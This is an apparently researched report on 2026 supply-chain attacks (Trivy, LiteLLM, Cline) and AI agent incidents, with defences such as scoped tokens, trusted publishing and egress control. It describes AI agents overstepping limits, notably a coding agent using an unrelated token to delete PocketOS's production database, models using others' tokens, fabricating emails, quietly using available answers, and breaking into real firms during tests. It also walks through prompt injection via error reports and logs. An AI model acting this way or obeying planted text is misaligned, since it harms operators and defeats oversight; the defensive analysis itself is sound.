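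At 17:43 the group labeled a commit carrying a real maintainer's name as version v0.69.4. The commit changed the instructions for building a release, but not Trivy's source code. An altered build step downloaded malicious source files from a domain that misspelled Aqua Security's name. Trivy's pipeline then built the program and published it through the usual channels. The Mac package manager Homebrew builds Trivy from the source code in the repository, so its copy of v0.69.4 was clean.

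The commit identified the altered step by its full hash. Pinning a step this way normally protects a pipeline from moved tags, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken the change for an improvement. But the hash only guaranteed that the pipeline would fetch the exact code the attacker had chosen.

The group also moved the tags of trivy-action, which more than 10,000 GitHub workflows mention. Aqua Security's summary and the official record both say that 76 of 77 tags moved, while Proulx counts 75 of 76 and the technical part of Aqua Security's report also uses 75. The official figure is the safer one. All the accounts agree that only the tag for version 0.35.0 was not moved, but the reason is less clear. Aqua Security credits a GitHub feature that locks releases, but elsewhere in its report says the tag already pointed to the commit the attacker was using as a base. The group also moved all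 seven tags of a companion action, setup-trivy.

The altered action stole secrets first and then ran a normal scan, so engineers saw the results they expected. It encrypted the secrets before sending them to the misspelled domain, whereas the tj-actions attacker had printed them publicly. If the transfer failed and the malware had found a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the encrypted file there. Egress control could block traffic to the misspelled domain but, as in the tj-actions case, would be less effective against traffic to GitHub.

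Aqua Security says it contained the attack at about 20:38, but some components stayed dangerous after that, according to its own list of exposure times. The malicious program was available for a little over three hours, until 21:42, and setup-trivy was exposed for four hours. Tags for trivy-action pointed to the malicious code until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attack began.

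The containment also failed to keep the attacker out. On 22 March somebody published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public. The altered release build could access the Docker Hub token three days earlier, which may explain how the images were published but not how the repositories were exposed. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers about images they downloaded between the evening of 19 March and 01:36 on 23 March. In the closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised on behalf of the maintainers and said that no earlier credential still worked.

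StepSecurity examined 767 public repositories and confirmed that 45 had run the malicious code. In five of those, the code could reach secrets the owners had added, such as cloud keys. The others presumably exposed only the tokens GitHub issues for a single run. Even so, Hirschberg reports that within a day TeamPCP had used stolen npm tokens to spread a worm to 47 packages.

### Why a scanner runs next to valuable tokens

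A scanner is most useful when it checks every version of a program just before release. Teams therefore tend to put it in the same pipeline as the release step, where it runs automatically with little supervision. It may also need its own token to fetch private images or inspect a cloud account, but it doesn't need a publish token to read source code.

In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Boost Security counts more than 230 secrets in the environment of LiteLLM's scanning job. They included tokens for PyPI and GitHub, cloud keys, database addresses and keys for most of the well-known language model providers. LiteLLM connects to all those providers and probably needed the keys for its tests.

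Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026): all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, long-lived publish credentials were stored there, and the pipeline installed whatever version of Trivy was newest. Pinning Trivy to an older version would have kept the malware out. Trusted publishing would have left no stored PyPI token to steal, though the malware could still have taken the cloud keys. Running the scan in a separate environment would have kept nearly all the secrets out of the malware's reach, even if nobody had detected it.

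### Which build leaked LiteLLM's token

Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious Trivy ran in their pipeline on CircleCI, a commercial build service. Boost Security checked a sample of the pipeline's public logs from 19 to 24 March and found only the clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows didn't use trivy-action either. Boost Security therefore suspects a developer or another job downloaded the malicious program from GitHub or Docker Hub.

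The sample doesn't rule out CircleCI. The malicious program was available for only a few hours, and a single run on the evening of 19 March could have leaked the token. LiteLLM's scanning job installed Trivy as a Debian package. Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) lists Debian packages among the affected downloads, but Boost Security's post on LiteLLM omits them.

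CircleCI remains the most likely source, because the job held the right credentials and LiteLLM can see more of its own records than outsiders can. But nobody has publicly identified the run that leaked the credentials. LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to confirm the source.

### The LiteLLM releases of 24 March

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline, as the person who released the unauthorised version of Cline had done. Its malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards and added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code would run even if no program used LiteLLM.

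Both versions searched for cloud keys, passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar (2026) names several AI tools, including CrewAI and MLflow, that could install it as a dependency.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Willison (2026) estimated "just a few hours" on the day. LiteLLM's figure is probably the better guide to how long people could download the packages from PyPI. LiteLLM's advice covers a longer period, until 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted them. This is a sensible precaution, since private copies can outlast the originals.

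LiteLLM says its official Docker image was safe because it pins its dependencies. Developers who had pinned version 1.82.6 or earlier were safe for the same reason.

The attacker also controlled the GitHub account of Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive. An outside researcher posted a public warning at 11:48, and an hour later the attacker used Dholakia's account to close it. Hijacked accounts then buried the discussion under comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security counted 293 of these among 334 comments. Starting shortly before 13:00, the attacker made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some held customers' production settings.

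The attacker could not have done any of this with a PyPI token, so they must have had GitHub credentials too. The scanning job's environment contained GitHub tokens, but it isn't clear whether one of them belonged to Dholakia.

LiteLLM rotated its credentials and paused releases until 30 March. It has since pinned its GitHub Actions and begun moving to trusted publishing. It also plans separate environments for tests, scans and releases, and a waiting period before it adopts new versions of third-party packages.

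### The exposure data of August 2026

On 11 August the security company CloudSEK published an analysis of what it believed the attackers had stolen. Headlines reported that the attack had affected about 434,000 pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations (e.g. Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*).

The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) instead describes the larger number as roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. A single pipeline that ran malicious code 50 times could have produced 50 files, so the number of distinct pipelines may be much lower.

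The count of organisations is also uncertain. StepSecurity's analysis of the same disclosure, cited by Corgea (2026), found 78,330 secrets belonging to 2,186 organisations. According to CPO Magazine, some credentials contained no name or address that could link them to an owner, so some victims may be missing. Other organisations may be listed even though they suffered no harm. Gridinsoft's *LiteLLM Breach May Have Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026) advises companies to treat a listing as a reason to check their own logs, not as proof of a breach.

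The data cover 19 to 24 March, but the malicious LiteLLM packages, which most headlines blamed, appeared only on 24 March. SOCRadar describes them as the final stage of a five-day collection that began with Trivy. A company that ran Trivy's action on 19 March could therefore be in the data even if it never installed LiteLLM.

CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the files came from confidential sources, so outsiders can't easily check its analysis. It has not shown that anyone used the credentials to enter most of the companies it names, including Samsung, Cisco and Airbus. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* says in its headline that the data leaked online, but CPO Magazine reports that CloudSEK found no sign of the secrets on criminal marketplaces. TechRadar also reports that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft.

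## Agents that use credentials they come across

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent ran into a problem during routine work, found a token that nobody had given it for the task, and used it. Neither the company nor its hosting provider reports any attacker, so filtering what outsiders write would not have prevented the deletion.

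### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found some credentials didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's software.

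The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, and the newest other backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

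Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. Crane's post was written before the recovery, so it is out of date on the most important point, whether PocketOS lost its data.

It's less clear which backups survived. Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, but adds that Railway now delays deleting backups too, which suggests the request had really deleted them.

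### A domain token that could delete a database

Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token was too powerful but disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer one. Crane writes that Railway's customers can't limit a token by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a single workspace and a single project, the last of which customers can narrow to one environment. PocketOS had an account-wide token. Abdelwahab says that "the right scope existed" but concedes that Railway's set-up steps made the account-wide token the easiest choice.

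That gives Railway too much credit, because its three types of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limit on what they can do there. Even if PocketOS had created a token to manage its customers' domains and restricted it to the production environment, that token could presumably still have deleted the production database. Railway also supports OAuth, which lets a user grant an application specific permissions, but it designed its OAuth support for third-party apps.

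Crane's criticism is therefore largely right about actions, though partly wrong about environments. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and Railway apparently didn't offer one for ordinary scripts.

### Why the agent could read the token

Most coding agents, like those in Tenet's June experiment, can open the developer's files. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper that proposes a more secure way for agents to log in, calls tokens stored in those files "ambient bearer secrets". Any program on the machine can read them, and they work from anywhere. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

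An agent may come across a token without searching for it. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied skills, add-ons that equip an agent for particular jobs. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found. Developers often print a value to check that a program has loaded it, and in the past only they would have seen it. Agent software passes printed output to the model, so a token printed this way ends up in the agent's context.

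Abdelwahab recommends that customers connect agents through Railway's MCP server instead. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets short-lived access and a fixed set of tools. This is much better than a permanent token in a file, but Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that it makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, and it could have done so even with the MCP server connected, unless somebody had also removed the old token.

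Teams can also store tokens with their hosting company instead of on a laptop, which hides them from a local agent but exposes them if the company is breached. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate attack on Railway in October, in which an intruder decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces.

### Deletion without a delay

If Crane had deleted the volume through Railway's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and Crane could have cancelled the deletion. Deletion requests to the API had no such delay. Railway has since added one, and Tom's Hardware interprets Railway's post as an admission of some responsibility.

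Crane also wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. An "are you sure?" prompt would probably have achieved little, because an agent that had chosen to delete the volume could have answered yes. The delay is the more dependable fix for lost data because it protects customers who click through warnings as well as those whose agents do. It also lets existing scripts keep sending the same request.

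The delay does not protect against other uses of a powerful token. An agent could still do immediate harm by using one to change a domain or copy customers' data.

### What the agent got wrong

The agent made two mistakes. It used a token without asking, and it assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. If it had been right about the volume, it would have deleted some test data, and Crane might never have learned about the token. Known cases are therefore probably a small and unusually harmful share of the total.

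Better control of tokens wouldn't stop an agent from mistaking a live database for a test one. In July, Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian news site SecurityLab that Claude Opus 5 had made this mistake and destroyed the live database. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in what can happen when an agent has unlimited permissions.

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain its actions, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, and it received a lot of press attention. The reply is good evidence that the instructions were in the agent's context, but weak evidence about why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches how the model chose its actions.

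The rule the agent quoted is also narrower than Crane suggests. It bans destructive git commands, such as those that overwrite a project's history, unless the user asks for them. A sensible engineer would apply the same caution to a database, but the rule doesn't cover databases. Crane's broader point still holds, because a model may not follow a written rule, so it matters that Railway's servers can reject a request.

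Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. In December 2025, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's includes a response from Cursor. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so the guardrails may have failed or been off.

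### What Anthropic knew about Opus 4.6

Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.6 take other people's tokens before releasing the model. Papirus retells two cases from its system card in the video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*. In one, an employee asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched the computer, found another person's access token and used that. In the other, which American Bazaar also describes, the model used a Slack token it had found to reach a system it wasn't meant to use.

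Anthropic also tested for this behaviour by giving models impossible tasks on a computer with a graphical interface. Each task had an obviously unwanted shortcut available, such as a hidden API or credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to take these shortcuts. Anthropic groups credentials with the other shortcuts, so the result doesn't show how often either model used a token.

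Opus 4.6 did worse on less blatant workarounds. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. When asked to label an issue in a missing repository, it created the repository and the issue. Unlike earlier models, it did this even when its instructions discouraged such workarounds.

The coding results were more reassuring. Anthropic tested the model in more than 100 realistic scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes, and found it more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5. But eleven weeks after its release, the model deleted PocketOS's volume. A model can be safer on average and still fail occasionally among a very large number of users. *LogJack* also found that the same model sometimes issued dangerous commands when there was no attack.

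An outside test found similar behavior, though it involved a software flaw instead of a token. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the security company Aikido had an agent use a fictional gym's booking system, and that the agent exploited a flaw there in nine of ten runs. Aikido tested only one application and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It thinks the model would have refused more often with reasoning on.

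### Whether newer models do it less

Newer Claude models act destructively less often, but they still do it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model acted destructively in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. These rates are far higher than a user would see, because the researchers had written part of the model's side of the exchange in advance.

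In Anthropic's monitoring, which gives a better idea of ordinary use, Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. A company whose agents produced 100,000 responses a week could still see up to ten such cases a week, and one might be enough to lose a database.

The card for the later Mythos 5, copied in *claude fable 5*, reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during these actions and concluded that the model represented them as transgressions. If so, teaching a model which actions are forbidden won't be enough by itself to prevent them.

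By October, Anthropic had a related test for its newest models. It gave them programming tasks with the answer accessible on the same computer and counted how often they used it without telling the user. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than the larger Opus 5.5. Copying an answer is much less serious than using an exposed token, but in both cases the model uses something because it is available.

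None of these results measures the use of found tokens separately, so they don't show how likely a current model is to repeat what happened at PocketOS. They also cover only Anthropic's models, so they don't show how other companies' models compare.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but they reached the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which this could have happened, according to *Anthropic discovered three cases where Claude broke into another system*. In *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, Muncaster (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case in September.

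At least two of the cases involved credentials. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how one model's code ran at a security company that automatically installs Python packages to check them for malware. The code took credentials there and used them to get further into the company's systems. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets. It then broke into one company's application, partly by using credentials the company had left exposed on a debugging page, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

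These cases differ from PocketOS because the researchers had told the models to break into something. Taking credentials was a normal part of the exercise, but the models were mistaken about whose credentials they were taking. The rate of three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, therefore doesn't show how often a coding agent will misuse a token. Most of the runs may never have involved a real company's systems.

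The models' responses to signs that the targets were real are more informative. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached live systems and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that the system was real, though it had already broken in. With only one example of each, these differences could be due to chance rather than progress. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low".

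### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The security start-up Cathedral said that in October its AI agents took less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems, through flaws in outside software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on a report in the Washington Post.

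Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Claude users' conversations, its source code and its models' weights were safe. It said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had blocked the access the same day. Crónica Viva reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

Cathedral's agents were doing what Cathedral wanted, and neither side's published account mentions a found token. Like the PocketOS case, this one involves the access that companies give to outside services. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told the Post that connecting third-party applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone. Each connection needs standing permission, and a flaw in the outside application can let someone else use that permission.

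## What the cases share and which safeguards break the chain

For each attack or accident, the last column of this table gives one change that would probably have stopped it. Other changes might also have worked.

| Case | Way in | What acted on it automatically | Power within reach | Harm | One change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google API keys | Keys that owners had published for maps and apps | Gemini, which accepted them | Uploaded files and the owner's budget | Real: owners reported large bills | Restricting each key to one service |
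| Sentry | Anyone could send error reports | Coding agents | A developer's files and tokens | Demonstrated on real companies' machines | Egress control that also covers npm |
| Sentry through Seer | Anyone could send error reports | Seer, then a coding agent | A developer's files and tokens | Demonstrated in a laboratory | Egress control that also covers npm |
| Datadog | Anyone could send log entries | A coding agent | Cloud credentials | Demonstrated in a laboratory | Egress control that also covers npm |
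| Cloudflare | Anyone could send a request for the firewall to log | A coding agent | The site's DNS records | Demonstrated in a laboratory | A read-only connection |
| AIOpsDoom | Anyone could send requests that fail | An operations agent | Administrator's rights on servers | Demonstrated in a laboratory | Hiding visitors' text from the agent |
| tj-actions | A stolen token that could move tags | Pipelines that fetched the tagged code | Each pipeline's tokens | Real: 218 repositories printed secrets | Pinning by hash |
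| Cline | Anyone could open an issue, and a publish token leaked | A sorting agent, then probably the nightly release job | Releases to npm and two extension stores | Real: one unauthorised release | Turning off token publishing on npm |
| Trivy | Anyone could submit a pull request | A job that ran the proposed code | A token for the whole organisation | Real: malicious releases | Keeping secrets out of that job |
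| LiteLLM | A token apparently stolen by the malicious Trivy | Probably a pipeline that installed the newest Trivy | More than 230 secrets | Real: two malicious releases | Pinning Trivy to a clean version |
| PocketOS | No outsider; a token lay in an unrelated file | A coding agent | The live database | Real: customers' bookings vanished until the host recovered them | A token that could only change domains |

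In the Sentry, Datadog, Cloudflare and AIOpsDoom attacks, the outsider supplied only text, and an agent carried out the attack with access it already had. Rotating tokens would not have helped, because the attacker had not stolen any. In the Google, tj-actions, Trivy and LiteLLM cases, attackers could get in without fooling a language model. A more cautious model would have made no difference, because a key worked for whoever held it, or a pipeline ran whatever code it received. Cline needed both sets of defences, because planted text could lead its agent towards the publish tokens, and one of those tokens was enough to release software from any computer.

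The attacks that relied on text alone were all researchers' demonstrations, while those that relied on tokens or ordinary automation did real harm. One likely reason is that a stolen token works every time until someone revokes it, whereas a planted error report does nothing until an engineer asks about errors, and may fail even then. Attacks through agents may also be harder to notice because each step uses access the company granted, so some real ones could be missing from the table.

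### Tokens that do less and expire sooner

A token with narrow permissions limits what a thief or a confused agent can do with it. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces one that lets a pipeline submit a new version of a package, but the version goes public only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. If Cline's pipeline had held only a token like this, the thief could not have released version 2.3.0 without a maintainer's approval.

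A stage-only token can still move dist-tags, the labels such as "latest" that decide which version people get by default. A thief could presumably point "latest" back to an old version with a known flaw, much as AIOpsDoom got agents to downgrade a database. GitHub advises protecting these tokens as carefully as any other token that can change a package.

Narrow tokens also create more work. Aqua Security used one token in at least 33 workflows, and giving each workflow its own would have meant storing and rotating at least 33 tokens. In *npm Trusted PublishingでOIDCを使ってトークンレスでCIからnpmパッケージを公開する*, a guide for Japanese developers, azu (2025) notes that narrow limits on tokens are hard to maintain when one repository holds many packages, so teams tend to give a token access to the whole organisation. A narrow scope would not have stopped the tj-actions attack, because the stolen token belonged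 to a bot that needed to change that repository, and the attacker only wanted to change it.

Expiry dates disable tokens that people have forgotten. In December 2025 GitHub revoked all of npm's older "classic" tokens and began issuing two-hour tokens to developers who log in, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). GitHub also set a maximum life of 90 days for the newer "granular" tokens, which previously had no limit, according to its *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks* describes a plan for a seven-day limit.

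Even a seven-day token lifetime might not have protected LiteLLM, whose token was probably stolen on 19 March and was used on 24 March. Cline's npm token still worked ten weeks after GitHub revoked classic tokens, so it must have been a granular token. Granular tokens that existed before the 90-day rule kept their old expiry dates. Shorter lifetimes also mean rotating tokens more often, which creates more chances to delete the wrong one, as Cline did.

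Revocation works only if it is complete, as Aqua Security learned from its partial rotation. Some npm tokens skip 2FA so that pipelines can use them. Until July, a thief with one could create more tokens or add a new maintainer, and so keep access after the owner revoked the stolen token. GitHub then removed those powers (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026), so a person now has to pass a 2FA check to make such changes.

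Revoking everything at once can interrupt a company's automation, and it can't undo what a thief has already done. Somebody began misusing Aqua Security's token less than 12 hours after it leaked, two days before the company disclosed the incident.

### Trusted publishing, step by step

Trusted publishing removes the stored publish token altogether. If the tea shop used it for the postcode checker on npm, a release would work like this:

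1. An engineer tells npm, once, which GitHub repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow. The statement follows a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC).
3. The workflow sends the statement to npm, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with those the engineer registered.
4. If they match, npm gives the workflow permission to publish that package for a short time.
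5. The workflow uploads the new version, and the permission soon expires.

A thief who later copies the pipeline's stored secrets will find no publish token among them.

PyPI introduced the method in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. Petri quotes GitHub as saying that a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, recommends it.

PyPI also has the clearest figures on adoption. According to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025), the share of files uploaded through trusted publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025. Total monthly uploads also grew, from 241,000 files to 377,000, so the number uploaded by other means rose from roughly 217,000 to about 280,000. Trusted publishing had therefore not yet reduced the use of ordinary tokens. At the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted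 more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing. Neither the share of uploads nor the project count shows whether the most widely installed packages have switched.

Switching to trusted publishing is not always possible. azu lists only GitHub's own runners and GitLab's shared ones as supported by npm, so a company that builds software on its own machines may have to move its release job. Until September 2026, some projects that did switch still had to store a token to move dist-tags, because npm's trusted publishing could not do so, as GitHub acknowledges in *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). GitHub has now added the permission, but maintainers have to turn it on.

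Old trusted publishing configurations can also be a risk, because each one names a workflow that npm will trust. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) reports that, since October, a configuration expires unless someone publishes with it successfully within 48 hours of its creation. This wouldn't have helped Cline, which had a working configuration but had also left ordinary token publishing enabled.

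Trusted publishing proves which pipeline made a release, not that the code is safe. In March, Trivy's own pipeline built the malicious version 0.69.4 and published it through the usual channels, so a statement from GitHub that the release came from that pipeline would have been true.

Voluntary adoption may soon matter less on npm. Starting around January 2027, GitHub plans to stop tokens that skip 2FA from publishing directly. Pipelines that now use these tokens will have to move to trusted publishing or have a maintainer approve each release.

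### Pinning, install scripts and Plugin4Shell

Pins need updating to bring in security fixes, and some evidence suggests that a delay before each update helps. PyPI dealt with 92% of the malware reports it received in 2025 within 24 hours, and with the rest within four days. A team that waits several days before installing a new version would therefore avoid many malicious releases, but not all, because PyPI counts the time from the report, and a malicious package may go unreported for weeks.

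Apache Magpie is an Apache Software Foundation project that publishes a secure set-up for coding agents. It pins the programs that build the sandbox but always installs the newest version of Claude Code to get security fixes quickly.

The Plugin4Shell flaw shows why that can be sensible. Coding agents install plugins from online marketplaces. To stop a plugin's owner from swapping in malicious code after a review, a marketplace records the hash of the reviewed commit, and the agent is supposed to install that commit. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the right hash but never checked that the code they received matched it.

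The flaw comes from the way git looks up names. A repository's owner can give a branch, a separate line of changes, a name that looks exactly like a commit's hash. When the agent asks for the hash, git may deliver the branch, whose contents the owner can change at will. The agent then installs the new code and reports that it installed the reviewed version. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, says the repair takes one line of code, which compares the installed commit with the pinned one and stops if they differ. (Gemini CLI had a slightly different version of the flaw.)

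*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore replace a harmless plugin that was already installed, without the victim doing anything. Gaining that control is plausible, since in earlier research AIR counted 925 add-ons that had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

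AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents overstates how many an attacker could easily have reached. According to AIR, GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so for three of the four agents an attacker would apparently have to host the plugin elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by 21 September, and Google is retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

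npm has also made new code less dangerous when it arrives. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless a team allows them, and by default it refuses packages that come straight from git repositories or web addresses, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Some genuine packages need their scripts, so teams have to review those and keep a list of the ones they trust.

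The new defaults should have stopped the script that Cline's unauthorised release used to install OpenClaw. They would also have blocked Khan's test package, which came from a git repository and relied on an install script. However, an agent with command-line access might turn the defaults off if the planted text told it to. They also do little against Tenet's attacks, in which the agent deliberately ran the package it had downloaded.

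### Marking what outsiders wrote

To protect an agent from text written by outsiders, a team needs to know where that text appears. Tenet recommends checking every MCP connection for ways an outsider could influence what it returns, SC Media reports. AIOpsShield automates part of this work for telemetry.

The marks are most useful to conventional software. A warning leaves the decision to the model, but a program that runs the agent's tool calls could follow a fixed rule. At the tea shop, for example, once the agent had opened a visitor's error report, the program could block it from installing packages for the rest of the session, however convincing the report was.

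The drawback is that the agent would lose its tools when an engineer most wanted a repair, because nearly every error report contains something a visitor's browser sent. Marks can also be lost before the text reaches the agent, as they would be when Seer restated a planted fix in its own words. Marking would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent was not following an outsider's text.

### Keeping reading apart from acting

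Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a useful design rule that builds on the "lethal trifecta". Under this rule, an agent should not combine all three of these without human approval: text from strangers, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to send data out or change something. If a job needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the team can split the job between agents.

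The part about changing things matters because an agent can do harm without sending data out. Stride's *Network egress control*, a post on a software company's blog, discusses the original trifecta, in which the third part is only a way to send data out. It concludes, "Close the exit and the composite risk collapses". That is true of data theft, but the Cloudflare attack stole no data. The agent did harm by changing the DNS records after reading a stranger's text.

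Tenet is stricter and objects to any agent that reads outside data and can also act on it. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it said that "wherever those two things meet, the door is open". This standard covers the Cloudflare attack even if the agent never sees private data. Taken literally, though, it would also rule out a coding agent that reads a customer's bug report and edits the code, which is one of the main reasons to have a coding agent.

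It seems better to draw the line based on how easily a person can catch and reverse the action. If an engineer reviews the agent's edit before it goes live, a planted bug report may waste some time but is less likely to harm customers. A DNS change that takes effect immediately leaves no time for that review.

Separation is less convenient, because an engineer has to carry out what the reading agent suggests. It also fails if one agent passes free text to another, as Seer did. The tea shop could have its reading agent pass on only an error number and the name of the file that failed, both checked by ordinary software. A recommendation to install a package then couldn't get through, although a false report could still send the coding agent to the wrong file.

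### What agent-jackstop changes

If a team can't separate reading from acting, it can restrict the agent's environment. For Claude Code and Cursor, Tenet's agent-jackstop limits network access to approved addresses and blocks access to the folders where developers usually keep cloud and server keys. It also requires approval for commands.

Callahan reports that a company can install these settings on all its computers through device management software, so it doesn't have to rely on each engineer to do it. The network rule is the main defence.

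Most of these controls would also help against accidents. The PocketOS agent deleted the database by sending a request to Railway, and the network rule would have blocked that request if Railway had not been on the approved list. But a company that hosts its software at Railway might well have approved that address.

Tenet itself considers sandboxes and better prompts insufficient. The press reports on agent-jackstop don't include the attacks' success rate with it switched on, so its effect is hard to judge. It should stop the demonstrated package downloads, but an attacker who knows the approved addresses could design an attack that uses them.

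### Egress control and permitted addresses

Good egress control starts by blocking all outbound traffic. Stride points out that a list of forbidden addresses can't work, because nobody can list every place an attacker might send data. It recommends a separate list of approved addresses for each agent and task, so that an agent reviewing code doesn't inherit the network access of one that builds it.

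Some agents already have such limits. *The frontier labs just made agent egress control official* (Daljeet, 2026) reports that Codex blocks internet access by default while it is working, according to OpenAI's documentation, and that Anthropic puts Claude Code behind a proxy that controls its traffic. Tenet nevertheless reports hijacking Codex in June, but the set-up it tested must have been able to reach npm, since the agent had to download the package from there.

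Tenet says that denying outbound access "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak", as Infosecurity Magazine reports. But a coding agent that installs packages needs npm on its approved list, and anyone can publish a package there. The agent could then download the malicious package, although the package would still be unable to send stolen data to an unfamiliar server. To prevent that download, a company can keep its own copy of the packages it has approved and let agents reach only that copy. Engineers would then have to wait for someone to approve each new package.

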